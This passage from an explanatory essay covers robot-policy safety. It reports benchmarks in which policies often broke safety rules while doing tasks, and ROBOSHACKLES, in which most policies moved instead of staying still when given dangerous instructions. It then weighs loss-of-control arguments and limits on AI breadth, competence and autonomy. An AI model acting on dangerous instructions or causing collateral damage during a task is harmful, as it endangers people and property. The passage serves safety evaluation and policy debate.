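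On tabletop tasks, 15 policies succeeded more than 90% of the time on average, but 18% to 28% of their attempts broke a safety rule. Results on kitchen tasks were worse, and 38% to 56% of each policy's successful attempts broke a rule. The table shows four of the nine policies in the kitchen tests. We calculated the last column from the published rates.

| Policy | Success rate | Attempts with no violation | Successes with a violation | Failures with a violation |
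|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 32% | 44% | 38% | 64% |
| π0.5 | 42% | 51% | 47% | 50% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 47% | 41% | 56% | 63% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 82% | 50% | 46% | 67% |

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded almost twice as often as π0.5 but was no safer. The results also suggest that failure does not keep weak robots safe. Across 18,000 attempts on both sets of tasks, 58% of failed attempts broke a rule, compared with 22% of successful ones. Part of that gap arises because the kitchen tasks caused both more failures and more violations. Within the kitchen tests, the gap was small for π0.5 and much larger for π0 and Xiaomi-Robotics-1.

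A violation wouldn't necessarily hurt anyone. Moving another object more than 5 millimetres could count as one, and the simulated scenes contained no people. In one kitchen task, every successful attempt by every policy broke a rule, so the task may require contact that the rules forbid. The simulator's contact forces are also imprecise. In a small test on a real arm, 4 of 26 successful attempts were unsafe, or about 15% (95% interval roughly 6% to 34%).

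Fan and colleagues also used the safety checks for training. They had π0.5 attempt a set of tabletop tasks and made 607 pairs of successful attempts, each with one safe and one unsafe attempt from the same starting position. After π0.5 was trained to prefer the safe attempts, the share of its attempts without violations rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs. Its success rate fell slightly, from 99.5% to 98.7%. Much of the unsafe behaviour was therefore avoidable, and the policies' original training may have done too little to discourage it.

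*OopsieVerse* (2026) simulated damage to objects and found a consistent gap between completing household tasks and completing them safely. It tested NVIDIA's GR00T without fine-tuning it for the tasks. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) tested eight robot policies and reported a tension between generalisation and safety. This tension would be a serious problem for robots meant to do many tasks, though better generalisation could also help a robot recognise an unfamiliar hazard.

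*ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) tested whether 13 policies would stay still when given dangerous instructions, some to harm a person directly and others to create hazards such as fires or falls. Ten families of models produced movement every time. This shows that they rarely refused to act, but not that they would have injured someone in every case, because the test counted almost any movement as unsafe. A policy trained only on demonstrations of people doing tasks presumably has few examples of refusal to learn from.

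Telling a robot to be careful might make it safer. *SafeStage* (2026) tests this by giving four policies an ordinary instruction, a general safety warning, or a warning specific to the situation. It scores safety before, during and after the task separately from success. The separate scores matter because a robot could successfully put a pan down but leave it somewhere dangerous.

Unsafe movements have also damaged real hardware, as in the robot tests of GPT-6 Astra. The model could handle many kinds of tasks and often interpreted requests correctly, but it still could not control a robot arm reliably.

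### Too many uses to test

Testing gets harder as the number of uses grows. Suppose a household robot has 100 tasks, and each may involve 50 kinds of objects in 20 kinds of rooms. That makes 100,000 combinations, and trying each ten times would take a million attempts. At five minutes per attempt, one robot would need about nine and a half years of continuous testing. A robot that folds five sizes of box in one factory would need 50 attempts, or about four hours.

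Developers don't have to test every combination separately. If dangerous failures share a cause, such as gripping too hard, a moderate number of varied tests may find it. Developers can also reuse safety checks. Fan and colleagues covered 58 tasks with eight types of rules and seven task templates, so adding a similar task doesn't require a new rule. The remaining danger is an unusual combination that nobody thought to test, which is more likely when users can ask a robot for almost anything.

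Robots that share one network also share its faults. Suppose a company sells 100 different robot products. If it trains a separate network for each, and every network has an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw, the company should expect one flawed product on average. It has about a 63% chance of at least one, but practically no chance that all 100 are flawed. If a single network runs all the products and has a 1% chance of a serious flaw that affects them all, the expected number is still one, but there is a 99% chance that none are flawed and a 1% chance that all of them are.

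When one general model does many kinds of work, a fault in it can affect all of them, even if they have nothing else in common. Copies of a specialist model would also share a fault, but only within one kind of work. Using one general model also helps developers who find a fault, because they can correct it for every product at once. They would then have to retest all the tasks, since further training that improves one can make another worse.

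### What a safer design should limit

People who propose narrow AI as a safer alternative could mean several policies. They might limit how many things a system can do, how well it does them, or how much it does without a person's approval. They could also limit only systems that are broad, skilled and autonomous at once.

Limiting breadth makes testing easier and reduces confusion between tasks. Carlsmith's example is an AI for scientific research that is useful for curing cancer but has no skill at hacking or persuasion. Such a system would be less dangerous than one that could do everything, and a society could still automate many kinds of work by building a separate system for each.

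The best argument against limiting breadth is that broad systems are often more useful and cheaper to develop. They can adapt when a factory changes its product, and broad pretraining helps with jobs that have little data. A ban on broad training could therefore make specialist systems worse too. Developers could instead restrict use, for example by training a network broadly but allowing it to control only a box-folding robot. This would greatly reduce the testing needed for that robot, though the network might keep abilities that another user could bring out. Limiting breadth also doesn't make a narrow system with a dangerous specialty any safer.

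Limits on competence address the last premise of the argument about losing control. Weak systems are less able to gain power, and Carlsmith argues that they also have more reason to cooperate with people. Aguirre proposes limiting capability roughly, through a legal cap of 10²⁷ operations on the total computation behind an AI's output. Gato's training used about 1/270,000 of that.

Carlsmith replies that developers will have strong incentives to make their systems more capable, so a safety method that works only on weak systems may soon become obsolete. In robots, incompetence also causes accidents, and few people would want a surgical robot to be less skilful for the sake of safety. Limits on force and speed make more sense, because they can reduce harm without making the robot worse at understanding its task.

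The case for limiting autonomy is strongest for general-purpose AI that plans over long periods. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that unchecked agency in generalist agents creates risks ranging from misuse to an irreversible loss of control. If an AI only answers questions or proposes plans, a person can reject a bad answer or plan before it is acted on.

However, approval takes time, and businesses will want to automate more of their decisions. A person also can't approve every movement of a robot that needs 20 commands a second. They could approve the whole task and keep an emergency stop within reach, but that wouldn't prevent a sudden collision. Limiting autonomy wouldn't stop a person from using a passive system's expert advice to do harm.

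Aguirre therefore proposes *strict liability* for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Their developers would have to pay for harm even if nobody could prove negligence. Developers could avoid this by showing that a system was weak, narrow or passive, or by giving strong enough guarantees of safety and control. A capable but narrow self-driving car would remain under existing regulation, and a weak general assistant would carry less liability than a powerful one.

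This approach fits the argument about losing control better than a limit on breadth does, because it does not restrict systems that satisfy only one or two of the argument's premises. The best objection is that the categories are hard to measure and a system may not stay in the same one. A broad agent could qualify as weak, then become good at one dangerous task after a few days of fine-tuning, perhaps by someone other than its developer. Regulators would need to reassess systems after such changes and test dangerous skills separately. Household robots would also need ordinary safety testing long before they became capable enough for the strictest rules to apply.
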